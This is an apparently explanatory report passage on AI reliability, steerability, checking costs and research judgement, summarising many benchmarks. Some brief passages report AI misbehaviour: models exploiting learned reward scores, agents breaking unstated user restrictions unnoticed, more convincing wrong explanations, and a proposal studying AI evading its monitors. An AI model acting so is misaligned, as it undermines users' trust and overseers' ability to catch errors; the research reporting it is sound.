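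*Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) reports tests of 18 models. The best five answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When the models had to be right consistently across repeated tries and question variants, their average fell to 85.8%, and the best score was GPT-6.2 Astra's 92.4%. When one correct answer in four tries was enough, all five scored 100%, so they were able to answer the questions but didn't always do so.

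About 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception, and longer reasoning helped much less with these than with text. This weakness matters particularly in design work, where an agent has to see that a letter is missing or a chart covers its caption.

Models generally fail at easy questions less often than their results on this exam suggest. The researchers kept only original questions that at least one of five models had got wrong in four tries, and they favoured failures that would look absurd. People would also get some questions wrong, particularly after answering a few hundred. The results are better evidence that a model can succeed at one version of a task and fail at another.

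### Does reliability take care of itself as models improve?

A model that was always right would not need any of these measures, because it would also be perfectly consistent and could safely state 100% confidence. Rabanser and colleagues accept this, but they point out that current models are far from perfect on realistic tasks and that researchers keep creating harder ones. As long as models make mistakes, two with the same success rate can differ in the way that agents A and B do.

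Some good evidence supports the objection. Claude Opus 5 got full marks in all 20 of its attempts at Mercor's simplified accounting tasks, which earlier models had often failed. In Humanity's First Exam, the gap between succeeding at least once and succeeding consistently was 80 percentage points for the worst model but under 8 for the best. Greater ability can therefore bring much greater reliability on a fixed set of tasks.

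The formula for outcome consistency partly hides this progress. A model that always fails a task scores 1 on it. A better model that succeeds half the time scores 0, and the score returns to 1 only when a model succeeds every time. Some of the flat trend in the Princeton study may come from models that had begun to solve tasks earlier models always failed. This could also help explain why smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones. A rise in pass^k would be clearer evidence of progress, because a model that always fails scores 0 on it.

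As models improve, people give them harder work. An accountant who has come to trust an agent with tables may ask it to prepare the whole month's accounts, and it again succeeds only some of the time. Two people can therefore disagree about whether AI is reliable and both be right, because old tasks become dependable while the newest and most valuable uses remain unreliable.

Even a perfect test record may be weaker evidence of reliability than it seems. An agent that fails one time in ten would still succeed 20 times in a row about 12% of the time. To be 95% confident that an agent fails less than once in a thousand attempts, a tester would need about 3,000 attempts without a failure. Those attempts would also have to resemble real work, where files arrive in new formats and clients phrase their requests differently. The acceptable failure rate depends largely on whether somebody will catch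 the failures.

Specialists' reliability is harder to measure, because a person who repeats a task remembers the first attempt. Professionals also differ widely, as Mercor's accountants did, so a client who hires an accountant at random takes a risk too. But after a few good months, the client knows more about that accountant's work and can keep the same person. A client can rely on an AI model's past work in the same way only if good results on one attempt predict good results on the next, and if the developer doesn't replace the model with a new version.

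## Why is it hard to get exactly the output you want?

A perfectly reliable model can still fail to produce what a user wants. For example, it might make an ornate logo every time for a client who wants a plain one. Either the model can't make a plain logo, or the client hasn't found a request that produces one.

Vafa and colleagues separate these two problems in an equation:

V_ideal − V_actual = (V_ideal − V_best) + (V_best − V_actual)

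V_ideal is the value to the user of the ideal output, V_best is the value of the best output the model can make, and V_actual is the value of the output the user ends up with. The producibility gap is V_ideal − V_best, and the steerability gap is V_best − V_actual. Suppose a client would give the ideal logo 10 points, the best logo the model can make 9, and the logo they actually get 5. The total shortfall is 5 points, with a producibility gap of 1 and a steerability gap of 4. A new model that could make the ideal logo would close the producibility gap, but the client might still end up with a 5-point logo.

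Good steerability isn't enough either. A model that could make only one picture would have no steerability gap, because every user would get the best it could do, but hardly anyone would want it. The researchers found a milder version of this trade-off when they limited the random seeds one image generator could use. The generator became easier to steer but less able to match pictures from other generators.

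### Reproducing a picture the model has already made

The steerability gap is hard to measure because nobody knows what the best picture for a particular user would be, or whether the model could make it. Vafa and colleagues solved this by choosing the goal themselves. They had a model generate a picture, showed it to a participant, and asked the participant to get the same model to make it again. The model had already made the picture once, so the producibility gap was zero and any difference between the original and the participant's version was due to steering.

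The study covered ten image generators, including DALL-E 3 and several versions of Stable Diffusion, with 277 participants and 554 goal pictures. Participants had five tries at matching each picture and saw each result before rewording their request. Other people rated 60% of the attempts unsatisfactory and were very satisfied with only 10%. The fifth try was closer to the goal than the first in 62% of cases, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

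Much of the participants' improvement came from having more tries. The researchers gave a language model each participant's first request and had it write variations without seeing the goal or any of the results. The best variation achieved 52% of the participants' improvement when the model had as many tries as they did, and 87% when it had 20.

The participants' descriptions were only part of the problem. Judges thought that 54% of the first requests described the goal picture better than they described the picture the model made. In those cases, the model didn't follow the request. In the other 46%, the request probably left out something important.

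A smaller study with five language models had similar results. Participants tried to get a model to reword a news headline to match a target headline. Judges were very satisfied with 17% of the results, and the last try was better than the first only about half the time. Participants weren't allowed to use words from the target headline, which stopped them from dictating it but also made the task harder than ordinary editing.

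Reproducing one exact picture is also harder than most real requests, which many different pictures could satisfy. The participants were paid survey-takers, not designers, and the models date from 2024 or earlier. The 60% is therefore a poor estimate of how often people are disappointed today, but the experiment is good evidence that users can't always get a picture the model is able to make.

Letting people choose between variations of a picture helped more than having them reword their request. In another experiment, with 500 participants, people typed one request and then chose between their current picture and two variations of it, for up to five rounds. The researchers used reinforcement learning, a method of training by trial and reward, to decide how different the variations should be. The average improvement was more than twice as large as with rewording. The last picture was closer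 to the goal than the first in 74% of cases, compared with 55% for rewording. Both groups used the same older model, Stable Diffusion 1.4, so the gain came from better steering. *DimSteer* (2026) applies a related idea to writing, with sliders for stylistic qualities that the software identifies automatically.

### Too much, too little, and changes nobody asked for

An editor who asks for a simpler paragraph may get one that is still too hard, or one that is simple enough but has lost its formal tone. *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* (Chang, Schnabel and colleagues, 2025) measures these errors separately. It calls the first miscalibration, which means changing the requested quality too much or too little, and the second a side effect, which means changing some other quality.

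They studied text rewriting because simple formulas can measure a text's reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length. Each quality gets a score from 0 to 1, so a text becomes a point in a space with one dimension per quality. In this example with two dimensions, a user wants a text to be much harder to read but no more formal:

| | Reading difficulty | Formality |
|---|---|---|
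| Original text | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| User's goal | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Model's version | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The steering error is the straight-line distance between the model's version and the goal, √(0.1² + 0.3²), or about 0.32. Miscalibration is the error in the requested direction divided by the size of the requested change. The user asked for a change of 0.5 and the model fell 0.1 short, so miscalibration is 0.1 ÷ 0.5, or 0.2. The side-effect score is the unrequested change divided by the total distance the text moved. The text moved √(0.4² + 0.3²), or 0.5, and the unrequested change in formality was 0.3, so the score is 0.3 ÷ 0.5, or 0.6.

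Chang and colleagues gave models 2,048 such requests, using all four qualities. Larger models were better at changing the requested quality by the right amount but caused nearly as many side effects as smaller ones. Even Llama 3.3 70B, which did best on side effects, had a median side-effect score of 0.72. When asked to make a text harder, it tended to make it more formal too, perhaps because difficult writing is usually formal. Its median steering error was 0.54 when difficulty and formality had to move in opposite directions, compared with 0.40 when they had to move in the same direction.

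Telling a model not to change anything else did not solve the problem. Generating many versions and keeping the closest one worked better, which shows that the models could produce more faithful rewrites but rarely did. However, the researchers' software could pick the closest version automatically because it had the exact goal to compare against, while a user would have to read up to 128 versions.

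The researchers also trained a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, with reinforcement learning that penalised steering error. This experiment covered only reading difficulty and formality.

| Average score (lower is better) | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Steering error | 0.300 | 0.119 |
| Miscalibration | 0.986 | 0.294 |
| Side effects | 0.147 | 0.160 |

The trained model made far more of the requested changes, but it caused side effects at about the same rate as the untrained model. This comparison is a little unfair to the trained model, because the untrained one copied the original text unchanged in 13% of cases, which avoids side effects but also fails to make the change. The trained model never did this. The test covered only one small model with two qualities to control, and a client's idea of a good rewrite usually involves many more.

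### How well do newer models edit images?

Current image generators can edit an existing picture, so users can change one part without describing the whole scene again. The best usually manage simple edits but often fail at difficult ones. For *TECCI* (Agrawal, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026), a Google test, people rated 1,315 edits by each of five leading models. An edit succeeded only if it averaged at least 4.5 out of 5 for following the instruction, for leaving the rest of the picture unchanged and for visual quality.

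Google's own Nano Banana Pro had the highest success rate, 22.3%. OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 followed instructions nearly as well, reaching the threshold on 42% of edits compared with 46% for Nano Banana Pro. But GPT Image 1.5 left the rest of the picture sufficiently unchanged in only 9.6% of edits, compared with 42.1% for Nano Banana Pro. A user who looked only at the requested change might think the two models were about equally good.

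Agrawal and colleagues deliberately chose edits that are hard for models, such as changing the time on a clock or showing a building from another angle. Nano Banana 2 succeeded nearly 80% of the time on colour changes in the hand-written part of the test. A model can therefore score low overall and still do well on many everyday requests.

A model can also change too little. *GEditBench v2* (2026), a comparison of 16 image editors, describes an "under-editing" trap, in which a model preserves the picture by barely carrying out the edit, much like copying a text unchanged when asked to revise it.

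OpenAI has since released GPT Image 2, which leads *MDMR-Bench* (2026), a test of 2,390 requests to combine several reference pictures. A request might be to put the chair from one photograph into the room in another. Strong models were better at combining visible objects than at transferring fine details or altering infographics. They still sometimes departed from the references, composed the picture poorly or made unnecessary changes.

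Models have become considerably better at making a long series of edits to a picture. In *MTEdit*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave models 100 pictures, each with eight successive instructions. An AI judge scored every edit from 0 to 10 for following the latest instruction and for consistency with the original picture and all the instructions so far.

| Model | Following, 1st edit | Following, 8th edit | Consistency, 1st edit | Consistency, 8th edit |
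|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1 Kontext | 8.3 | 2.1 | 8.8 | 1.8 |
| FLUX.2 klein 9B | 9.1 | 6.1 | 9.2 | 5.4 |
| GPT Image 2 | 9.0 | 7.1 | 8.7 | 5.8 |
| Nano Banana Pro | 9.8 | 8.8 | 9.8 | 7.5 |

The two FLUX models come from the same company, and the newer one did far better over a long series of edits. Scores fell partly because of a strict rule. If either score dropped below 6, both became zero for all later edits of that picture. A model that had already failed on 20% of the pictures but averaged 8.9 on the others would therefore score 7.1. The rule suits an AI working through a list of edits unsupervised, but a user would normally undo a bad edit and try again.

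Pictures deteriorate over repeated edits because the small errors in each edit become part of the input for the next. In *ACEdit*, Dorfman, Goren and colleagues (2026) gave FLUX.2 klein 15 instructions in a row, ten of which just told it to keep the image as it was. The picture still lost fine detail and its colours shifted. They reduced the problem by training the model on its own earlier outputs, with corrections from a second model that was always given the clean original and all the instructions so far.

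### Following many instructions at once

Language models have become very good at following one or two simple instructions, such as a word limit or a required keyword, but they still have trouble meeting several requirements at once. *ComplexIF* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on conversations with four to ten user messages. The final answer had to satisfy one to three format rules, which a program checked. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, satisfied all the rules in 48.4% of the tasks.

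The number of rules mattered much more than the length of the conversation. With three rules, most models succeeded about a third as often as with one. They broke early rules no more often than recent ones, so forgetting was not the main problem. The tasks were also possible, because the researchers kept only those that GPT-5.4 or Claude Opus 4.6 had solved at least once in eight tries. At least for the strongest models, then, much of the failure was a steerability gap, meaning they could follow the rules but did not do so reliably. However, some of the rules, such as using particular words an exact number of times, are artificial, and few clients would care about them.

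Models do seem to follow instructions less accurately in longer conversations. In *SEQUOR* (2026), which has 1,400 conversations of 50 turns each, accuracy fell as the conversations went on but recovered when the researchers reset the instructions partway through. This suggests that the build-up of instructions is a large part of the problem, which would fit the results from *ComplexIF*.

Models do much better when each instruction applies to a particular part of the work. In *LIFT*, Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues (2026) had models write documents with up to 80 instructions about style and content. The scores below run from 0 to 1.

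| Model | Instructions tied to sections | Instructions for the whole text |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.96 | 0.71 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.94 | 0.66 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.88 | 0.65 |

The whole-text tasks were harder even though they contained far fewer instructions, but they also came without an outline, which may explain some of the difference. Still, a user who wants a table in the third section and a formal tone in the introduction has good reason to give those instructions section by section.

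### Why a specialist can be easier to direct

Suppose a restaurant owner tells a designer that her new menu should feel "warmer". The designer may ask whether she means the colours, the photographs or the wording. If she then says the headings are too big, the designer can shrink them without changing anything else. When she later orders a wine list, the designer will probably remember that she hates italics. Because the designer does these things, the owner doesn't need to write a complete and precise brief.

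AI tools have some of the same abilities but use them less dependably. Chen and colleagues tested how well image editors followed short requests that make sense only given earlier ones, such as making flower stems a little longer each time. GPT Image 2's score for following instructions fell from 9.9 on the first request to 7.7 on the fourth, and Nano Banana Pro's fell from 9.7 to 6.4. Some models also failed to follow standing instructions, such as making new objects out of silver.

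Directing an AI has advantages too. The restaurant owner can see twenty menus in a few minutes, while each new version from a designer may cost money and take days. She can also reject all twenty without an awkward conversation. The tests of image editing compare models only with each other, so they don't show how large a designer's advantage is for a client who needs something specific.

### Do AI agents ask the right questions?

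AI agents can ask for missing information, which often helps. In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) took tasks that agents could already do and removed important details from the instructions. In some runs, the agent could ask a simulated user who knew the missing details. The table shows the share of tasks in one set that Claude Opus 4.5 completed at least once in three attempts.

| Details removed | Without questions | With questions |
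|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | Not tested |
| One | 61% | 74% |
| Two | 39% | 81% |

Asking the user questions helped more when two details were missing, perhaps because the larger gap was easier to notice or because the user had more to tell. GPT-5.2 asked too many questions, and Gemini models asked too few. Vague wording could be particularly harmful, because an agent told to use "the file" sometimes confidently picked the wrong one, whereas an instruction that didn't mention a file might have prompted a question.

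Agents seem to be worst at asking about restrictions on what they may do. In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran five models 20,160 times on 48 tasks with complete, vague or missing information. When the goal was unclear, task completion fell by 57 percentage points. When the restrictions were unclear or missing, completion fell by only 2 points, but the share of runs that respected the restrictions fell by 73 points. For example, an agent might finish a scheduling job by opening a private profile that the user had meant to be off limits.

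An unclear goal can stop an agent from continuing, which gives it a reason to ask, but it can keep working without a restriction nobody mentioned. Nobody answered the agents' questions in this experiment, but Huang and colleagues estimated that answers would have rescued some of the unfinished work without preventing most of the restriction violations. Faulting an agent for breaking a rule nobody mentioned is somewhat harsh, and a new employee might break some of the same rules. But a user who sees only the finished work may never learn that a rule was broken.

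How often agents ask questions depends partly on product design. In the same experiment, it varied more between the programs used to run the models than between the models themselves. Developers could therefore make agents ask more often without waiting for better models, though each question interrupts the user.

Questions help only if the user can answer them, and people often don't know what they want until they see it. Human designers have the same difficulty with their clients, which is one reason they show rough sketches first. But good questions can help people work out what they want. In a user study, *Adaptive Prompt Elicitation for Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) compared ordinary prompting with a system that asks structured questions about the picture a user has in mind. Participants gave the system an average rating of 4.91 for helping them express what they intended, compared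 with 3.88 for ordinary prompting. One participant, though, concluded that the image they had in mind "seemed to be impossible to be created", and if the model really couldn't produce it, no question could have helped.

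## Why does it matter how easily mistakes can be caught?

The case for paying a specialist depends partly on verifiability, which is how easily and reliably someone can tell whether an output is right. A client who asked for a plain logo and got an ornate one can see the mistake at a glance and try again, but a client with a wrong tax return may not notice until the tax authority writes years later. The tax client therefore has much more reason to pay a specialist, even if AI makes mistakes equally often in both kinds of work.

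### Four ways to check a piece of work

Some professional work is easy to check and some is hard, and the same is true of the examples the AI researcher Jason Wei gives in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*. A sudoku takes a while to solve but very little time to check. Adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as long to check as to do, because the checker has to do the sum again. A new diet takes a moment to propose but years to test.

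| How people find the mistakes | Examples | Cost of checking |
|---|---|---|
| A program checks the work | A proof in a formal language, or code with good tests | Usually small, once somebody has written the check |
| An expert reads it | A label against the client's brief, or a citation against the decision it cites | Less than doing the work |
| Someone does it again | A long sum, or a search of 300 files for anything relevant | About as much as doing the work |
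| People wait for the consequences | A diet, or a tax position that an auditor may challenge | Months or years |

Most pieces of work need more than one of these checks. A program can confirm that a tax return adds up, and an adviser can quickly see whether it uses the right form. But the adviser may have to go through the client's files again to find out whether a source of income is missing.

How hard it is to check an AI's work also depends on who is checking. A cardiologist might need a minute to check an AI's reading of a heart trace, while the patient can't check it at all. So the people with the most to gain from an AI's expertise are often the least able to notice its mistakes.

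Preparation can make work easier to check. Wei's examples are an answer key for a mathematics competition and a thorough set of tests for a program. But the preparation can take a long time. The developers who wrote FrontierCode's programming tasks and grading criteria spent over 40 hours on each task. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, a theoretical paper from 2026, argues that some tasks become checkable once a company supplies the missing context, such as its internal documents. It says other tasks have a subjective part that no context removes, and recommends leaving that part to a person.

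### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematics is the clearest case of machine checking. Lean is a programming language for writing definitions, statements and proofs so precisely that a computer can check every step. If a step doesn't follow from the earlier ones, Lean rejects the proof, however convincing it looks to a reader. Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, explains that Lean's library, Mathlib, already holds a large body of checked mathematics that new proofs can build on.

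On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an internal model, with solutions to or progress on 372 mathematical problems. It withdrew three of them the next day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. About 45% of the manuscripts came with Lean code, but the three withdrawn ones did not, according to *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on Xena, a blog for mathematicians learning Lean. A person can easily miss a wrong sign in a long calculation, but a proof that depends on it will not pass Lean's check.

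A reader still has to check that the Lean code states the right theorem. In Fermat's Last Theorem, for example, aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when a, b and c are positive whole numbers and n is 3 or more. Lean's natural numbers include zero, so forgetting to exclude it makes the statement false, since 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Someone would soon notice that mistake, because nobody could prove the statement. A statement that is true but weaker than the one in the paper is more misleading, because Lean will accept its proof. Xena found that for around 38 of 290 OpenAI results with Lean code, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One manuscript presents a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only a corollary from the paper, so the code doesn't prove the conjecture. OpenAI had not said that the code covered everything.

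Later that month, Axiom Math released a computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a complete list of the building blocks of finite symmetry. The human proof fills about 15,000 pages across more than 500 articles. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how the company's engineers and mathematicians directed dozens of AI agents for 24 days to produce 43.1 million lines of Lean.

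Nobody could read that much code carefully. Xena counts around 5,600 lines of crucial definitions behind the statement of the theorem, and a group theorist who wants to know exactly what Axiom proved can read only those lines, because the computer checks the rest. The proof is itself good evidence that the definitions are right, because if the list were missing a group, the theorem would be false and impossible to prove.

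Mathematicians are still needed. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026), in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, agree that AI has become remarkably good at proving theorems, but warn that a hasty effort to put all of mathematics into Lean could do lasting damage. Even so, a mathematician can use an AI's proof without trusting the AI, because a computer can check a proof written in Lean. Few other professions can define a correct answer precisely enough to check it this way. A lawyer, for example, can't write down in a formal language what would make a brief persuasive and then have a computer confirm that it is.

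### Do models learn best where checking is cheap?

How easily mistakes can be caught also influences what models become good at. In reinforcement learning, if a program can check a model's answers, developers can reward the correct ones on a huge scale without paying anyone to grade them. For other work, they train a second model to predict which answers people would prefer, and use its score as the reward. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to this kind of training, explains that the first model can find and exploit weaknesses in that score, while flattery doesn't change the results when a program runs tests.

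Wei proposes a "verifier's law", which says that the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. Training is easiest when people agree on what a good solution is and a computer can check solutions in seconds, many at a time. It also helps if the check closely tracks real quality and can rank solutions rather than only pass or fail them. A puzzle about fitting shapes into the smallest possible hexagon meets all these conditions, while a legal brief meets hardly any.

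In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested part of this idea. They trained copies of a small language model, Qwen3-4B, on 5,000 requests each. One copy was trained on competition mathematics, and a program checked its answers. Another was trained on open-ended conversation, and a trained model scored its responses. The last column of the table shows how often an AI judge preferred the model's answer to a rival model's, adjusted for length.

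| Training | Mathematics | Programming | Open-ended conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6% | 58.5% | 4.3% |
| Mathematics, checked by a program | 79.8% | 82.9% | 29.9% |
| Conversation, with a learned score | 79.2% | 82.3% | 61.2% |

Rewarding checkable answers did much less for conversation than the learned score did, as one would expect from Wei's argument. But the learned score improved mathematics and programming almost as much as the answer-checking program did, without using any correct answers, so models can improve at checkable work without a checkable reward. In mathematics, the program's largest advantage was on the hardest competition problems, where the model scored 14.3% with the program and 11.7% with the learned score. The program also led on a second programming test, by 61.1% to 56.4%. The experiment used a small model and measured conversation by an AI judge's preference,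 which is weak evidence of whether a specialist would approve of the answer.

The pattern across today's models is real but may look stronger than it is. Wei notes that nearly all popular benchmarks are easy to check, so researchers have better records of progress on checkable tasks than on other tasks. Training a model on checkable rewards can also teach it the wrong lesson. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, points out that such rewards usually capture only a narrow notion of quality. This may be one reason METR's maintainers rejected so much code that had passed its tests.

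### When does an AI draft save time?

Most professional work still needs a person to check it. GDPval's calculation assumes that the expert starts again after every failed draft, but a more general version allows for repairs. Let P be the time needed to prompt the AI, V the time to check the draft, q the chance that it needs repair, R the time a repair takes, and H the time to do the whole job by hand. On average, the draft saves time only if

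P + V + qR < H

Suppose a report takes four hours to write by hand, while prompting an AI for a draft takes 0.25 hours. If half of all drafts need repair and each repair takes three hours, repairs add an average of 0.5 × 3, or 1.5 hours, per draft.

| Time to check | Total with AI | Compared with four hours by hand |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 0.25 + 1 + 1.5 = 2.75 hours | Saves 1.25 hours |
| 2.25 hours | 0.25 + 2.25 + 1.5 = 4 hours | No difference |
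| 3 hours | 0.25 + 3 + 1.5 = 4.75 hours | Loses 0.75 hours |

The model is equally accurate in all three rows. If checking takes three hours, the draft saves time only when the chance that it needs repair is below 25%, and even a flawless model would save only 45 minutes if the user kept checking its work. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) applies the same reasoning to GDPval, where experts took 109 minutes to review work that takes 404 minutes to do by hand. As long as they review everything, GPT-5 can make them at most 3.6 times as fast, however accurate it becomes.

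*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) argues that even with perfect automatic checking, users would still have to specify an unfamiliar task in their prompts, because they can know that an output is wrong without knowing what the right one would be.

When checking is quick, a user can also ask for another draft instead of repairing a bad one. Patwardhan and colleagues calculated how generating and reviewing new versions until one is good enough would affect an expert's speed. With GPT-5, the expert would work 1.39 times as fast as unaided, compared with 1.12 times for a single try. With GPT-4o, the expert would work at less than half the unaided speed, because most versions fail and each one needs another review. If reviewing GPT-5's work took five minutes instead of 109, the expert would be over 16 times as fast by the same formula. The formula assumes that every new attempt has the same chance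 of success, so it overestimates the speedup on tasks that a model always fails.

### The cost of the mistakes that nobody finds

This calculation assumes that the checker finds every mistake. Missed mistakes cost money or take up time later, which affects how much checking is worth paying for. Errors in 5% of cases at $100 each cost an average of $5 a case, while errors in 0.5% of cases at $5,000 each cost $25. Paying an expert $10 a case to find every error would waste money in the first situation but be well worth it in the second, even though errors there are ten times rarer. A firm that one error could bankrupt should pay for more checking than these averages would justify.

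Lijo uses an example to work out how long someone should keep checking a draft. In it, a missed error wastes 600 minutes later, fixing it now takes ten, and finding an error, if there is one, takes five minutes on average. If x is the chance that the draft still contains an undiscovered error, another minute of checking has roughly an x/5 chance of finding it, which would save 590 minutes. Checking is worthwhile as long as 590 × x/5 is more than 1, so the checker should stop when x falls to about 0.85%.

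If the model makes errors in 10% of drafts, the checker should spend about 12 minutes on each. If a better model makes errors in only 1%, less than a minute is enough. In both cases, about 0.85% of the finished documents contain an error, so the better model makes the work faster but not more accurate. Making errors easier to find would improve both speed and accuracy. If finding an error took one minute instead of five, the checker would stop when about 0.17% of the documents still contained one.

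The example assumes that errors are as easy to find in the work of strong models as in that of weak ones, which may be too optimistic. In *Justified or Just Convincing?*, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) asked AI raters to judge models' answers from their explanations. Among seven models, the more accurate ones tended to give explanations that were less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones. The researchers also followed two small models through training. One of them, Tulu3.1-8B, gave some wrong answers to school mathematics problems that the raters had thought were right when they saw no explanation. Once they saw the explanation, the raters caught 72% of these wrong answers before the model was trained on people's preferences and 60% afterwards, probably because its wrong explanations had become more fluent.

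Trusting a model too much also causes problems. Lijo had an AI reviewer check short briefs containing nine figures from company filings. When told the true error rate, the reviewer let no wrong figures through. When told that errors were ten times rarer than they really were, it checked seven fewer figures per brief and missed an error in 22.5% of the briefs. The experiment used only one model, and people may behave differently. A reviewer who skips checks looks more productive until somebody finds the errors. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) predicts that the cost of producing work with AI will fall faster than the cost of checking it, and that this will push firms to use more unchecked work.

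### Why proving a low error rate takes thousands of cases

A firm can safely stop checking only if it has good evidence that serious errors are rare enough. Suppose a model's true failure rate is 1 in 1,000. It has a 99.9% chance of handling one case without a failure, so its chance of handling 3,000 cases without one is 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. A model that fails more often would have an even smaller chance. A firm that sees 3,000 cases without a failure can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 1,000.

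| Failure rate to rule out | Cases needed without a failure |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | About 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | About 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | About 30,000 |

If there is a single failure, the number of cases needed to show a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 rises to about 4,700. Somebody also has to check every case properly to know whether it failed. At GDPval's average of 109 minutes each, reviewing 3,000 cases would take 5,450 hours, or nearly three years of full-time work.

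For work that people can check only by waiting, testing whether an AI is reliable enough may be impossible in practice. A firm that wants evidence from 3,000 tax audits could wait years for it, and by then the developer will probably have replaced the model. The AI may be excellent at such work, but nobody can show that it is safe to leave unchecked. Mathematics avoids this problem because Lean, a proof-checking program, rejects faulty proofs, so a model that fails 999 times out of 1,000 can still supply a sound one.

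### Standards in aviation and industrial safety

Some industries require failure rates far below what a test of 3,000 cases could establish. Aviation's target is one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. Demonstrating that by the same method would take about three billion flight hours without such an error, or over 340,000 years for a single aircraft. Standards for industrial safety equipment, such as a system that shuts down a chemical plant to prevent an explosion, set several levels of strictness. Rabanser and colleagues put the strictest, SIL 4, at a probability of dangerous failure below 1 in 100,000.

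Engineers can't reach such figures by counting successes, so they also study how a system could fail. Rabanser and colleagues describe how regulators model thousands of possible failures in nuclear reactors and require tests of aircraft sensors in extreme temperatures. Backups also help, because if two independent instruments each fail on one flight in 10,000, both will fail on only one flight in 100 million.

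These methods are harder to apply to AI. An engineer can list the ways a valve might stick, but nobody can do the same for the ways a language model might misread a contract. Two copies of the same model also make poor backups for each other, because they are likely to make the same mistakes. Models from different companies may be better backups, as they were in the NOHARM tests of medical advice, but they are still not fully independent.

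Hardly any office work needs aviation's standard, and a firm that insisted on it for slides would waste money. But an error rate of 1 in 1,000 may be far too high for medicine. At that rate, a hospital group that wrote 10,000 prescriptions a day would make ten dangerous errors daily.

### Are people held to the same standard?

Accountants don't have to complete 3,000 flawless returns before seeing a client, and experts also miss errors when they check each other's work. Some of the best mathematicians in the world worked on the classification of finite simple groups, yet Axiom's agents found 34 noteworthy problems in its published proof, along with many minor ones. The most substantial concerned a key theorem, the Unbalanced Group Theorem. Cook (2026) explains in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* that the theorem is true but its proof was wrong.

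A fair comparison therefore counts the time spent checking the professional's work as well as the AI's. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that their calculation leaves out the time spent reviewing human work and the possibility that this work is also unsatisfactory. Including that review can change which method is faster. In the four-hour example, a three-hour check brought the AI method to 4.75 hours, slower than working by hand. If a colleague would spend an hour reviewing the human-written report anyway, working by hand takes five hours and the AI method is slightly faster.

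There are still good reasons to ask for more evidence from an AI. Suppose 1,000 accountants have 100 clients each, and each accountant has a 1 in 1,000 chance of misreading a new tax rule. On average, one accountant gets it wrong and 100 clients file incorrect returns. If all 100,000 clients used one AI model with the same chance of misreading the rule, the average would be the same. But in most years there would be no incorrect returns, and in a bad year all 100,000 could be wrong.

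It is also more practical to require 3,000 checked cases of an AI than of a person. An accountant might need decades to complete that many tax returns, and the results would apply only to that accountant. A developer can run the cases in parallel and share the cost among everyone who uses the model. The human error rate remains the right standard for deciding whether to use the AI, but for most professions nobody has measured it well enough to compare the two.

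## Do models lack the judgement of an expert?

A research director who chooses between two projects may need a year to find out whether the choice was good, and may never learn how the other project would have turned out. People often say that experts have the judgement for such decisions and AI doesn't. To test this, researchers need a way to measure judgement, which includes choosing what is worth doing, telling better work from worse, and knowing when one's own result is weak. Knowing that a result is weak takes more than calibration, because someone can be rightly confident that a result is correct even though it is too trivial to publish.

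Most direct tests of models' judgement involve research, particularly AI research, so they are only indirect evidence of how models compare with doctors, lawyers or designers.

### Which research proposal is better?

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether models can pick the better of two research proposals in AI safety, the field that aims to prevent harm from AI systems. One proposal is to measure whether an AI can get past its monitors more easily if it can observe details of how they work, such as delays in their responses.

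Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, and ten AI safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored them from 1 to 5. Four researchers read each proposal. They first worked alone, with about six minutes per proposal, and agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time, hardly more than chance. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

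Anthropic explains in its summary of the work that the test relies on cases where people agree, because nobody knows which proposals are actually better. The final version has 92 pairs in which one researcher was strongly confident about both proposals and scored them at least two points apart. Other researchers who had not discussed the proposals with that researcher agreed with the choice an estimated 77% of the time.

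Claude Fable 5 scored highest of 19 models, at 60%, and the lowest score was about 41%. Flipping a coin for each of the 92 pairs would usually give a score between 40% and 60%, so the other 18 models did no better than guessing. With 19 models, one might reach 60% by luck. Fable 5's score rose from 48% to 60% as it reasoned for longer, which is better evidence that it has some judgement. Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 came out after Fable 5 but did no better than guessing.

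Part of the problem was that models often focused on how well a proposal answered its question, such as how to test defences that keep failing against new kinds of attack. The scoring guide given to both researchers and models included an instruction not to do this. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, accuracy rose by 17 percentage points on pairs of proposals that shared one, but there were only 18 such pairs, so the gain amounts to about three more judged correctly. The models' judgements also changed when the two proposals swapped places, and in some cases the stated probability shifted by 25 points.

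*TASTE* may be unusually hard for models because Opus 4.6 had already graded the proposals and removed the ones it thought poor. A model might do better with an ordinary set of proposals, where some are obviously bad. On the forum LessWrong, one commenter also objected that neither the people nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. But this limited both sides, and the researchers still did better.

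### Can agents do original research?

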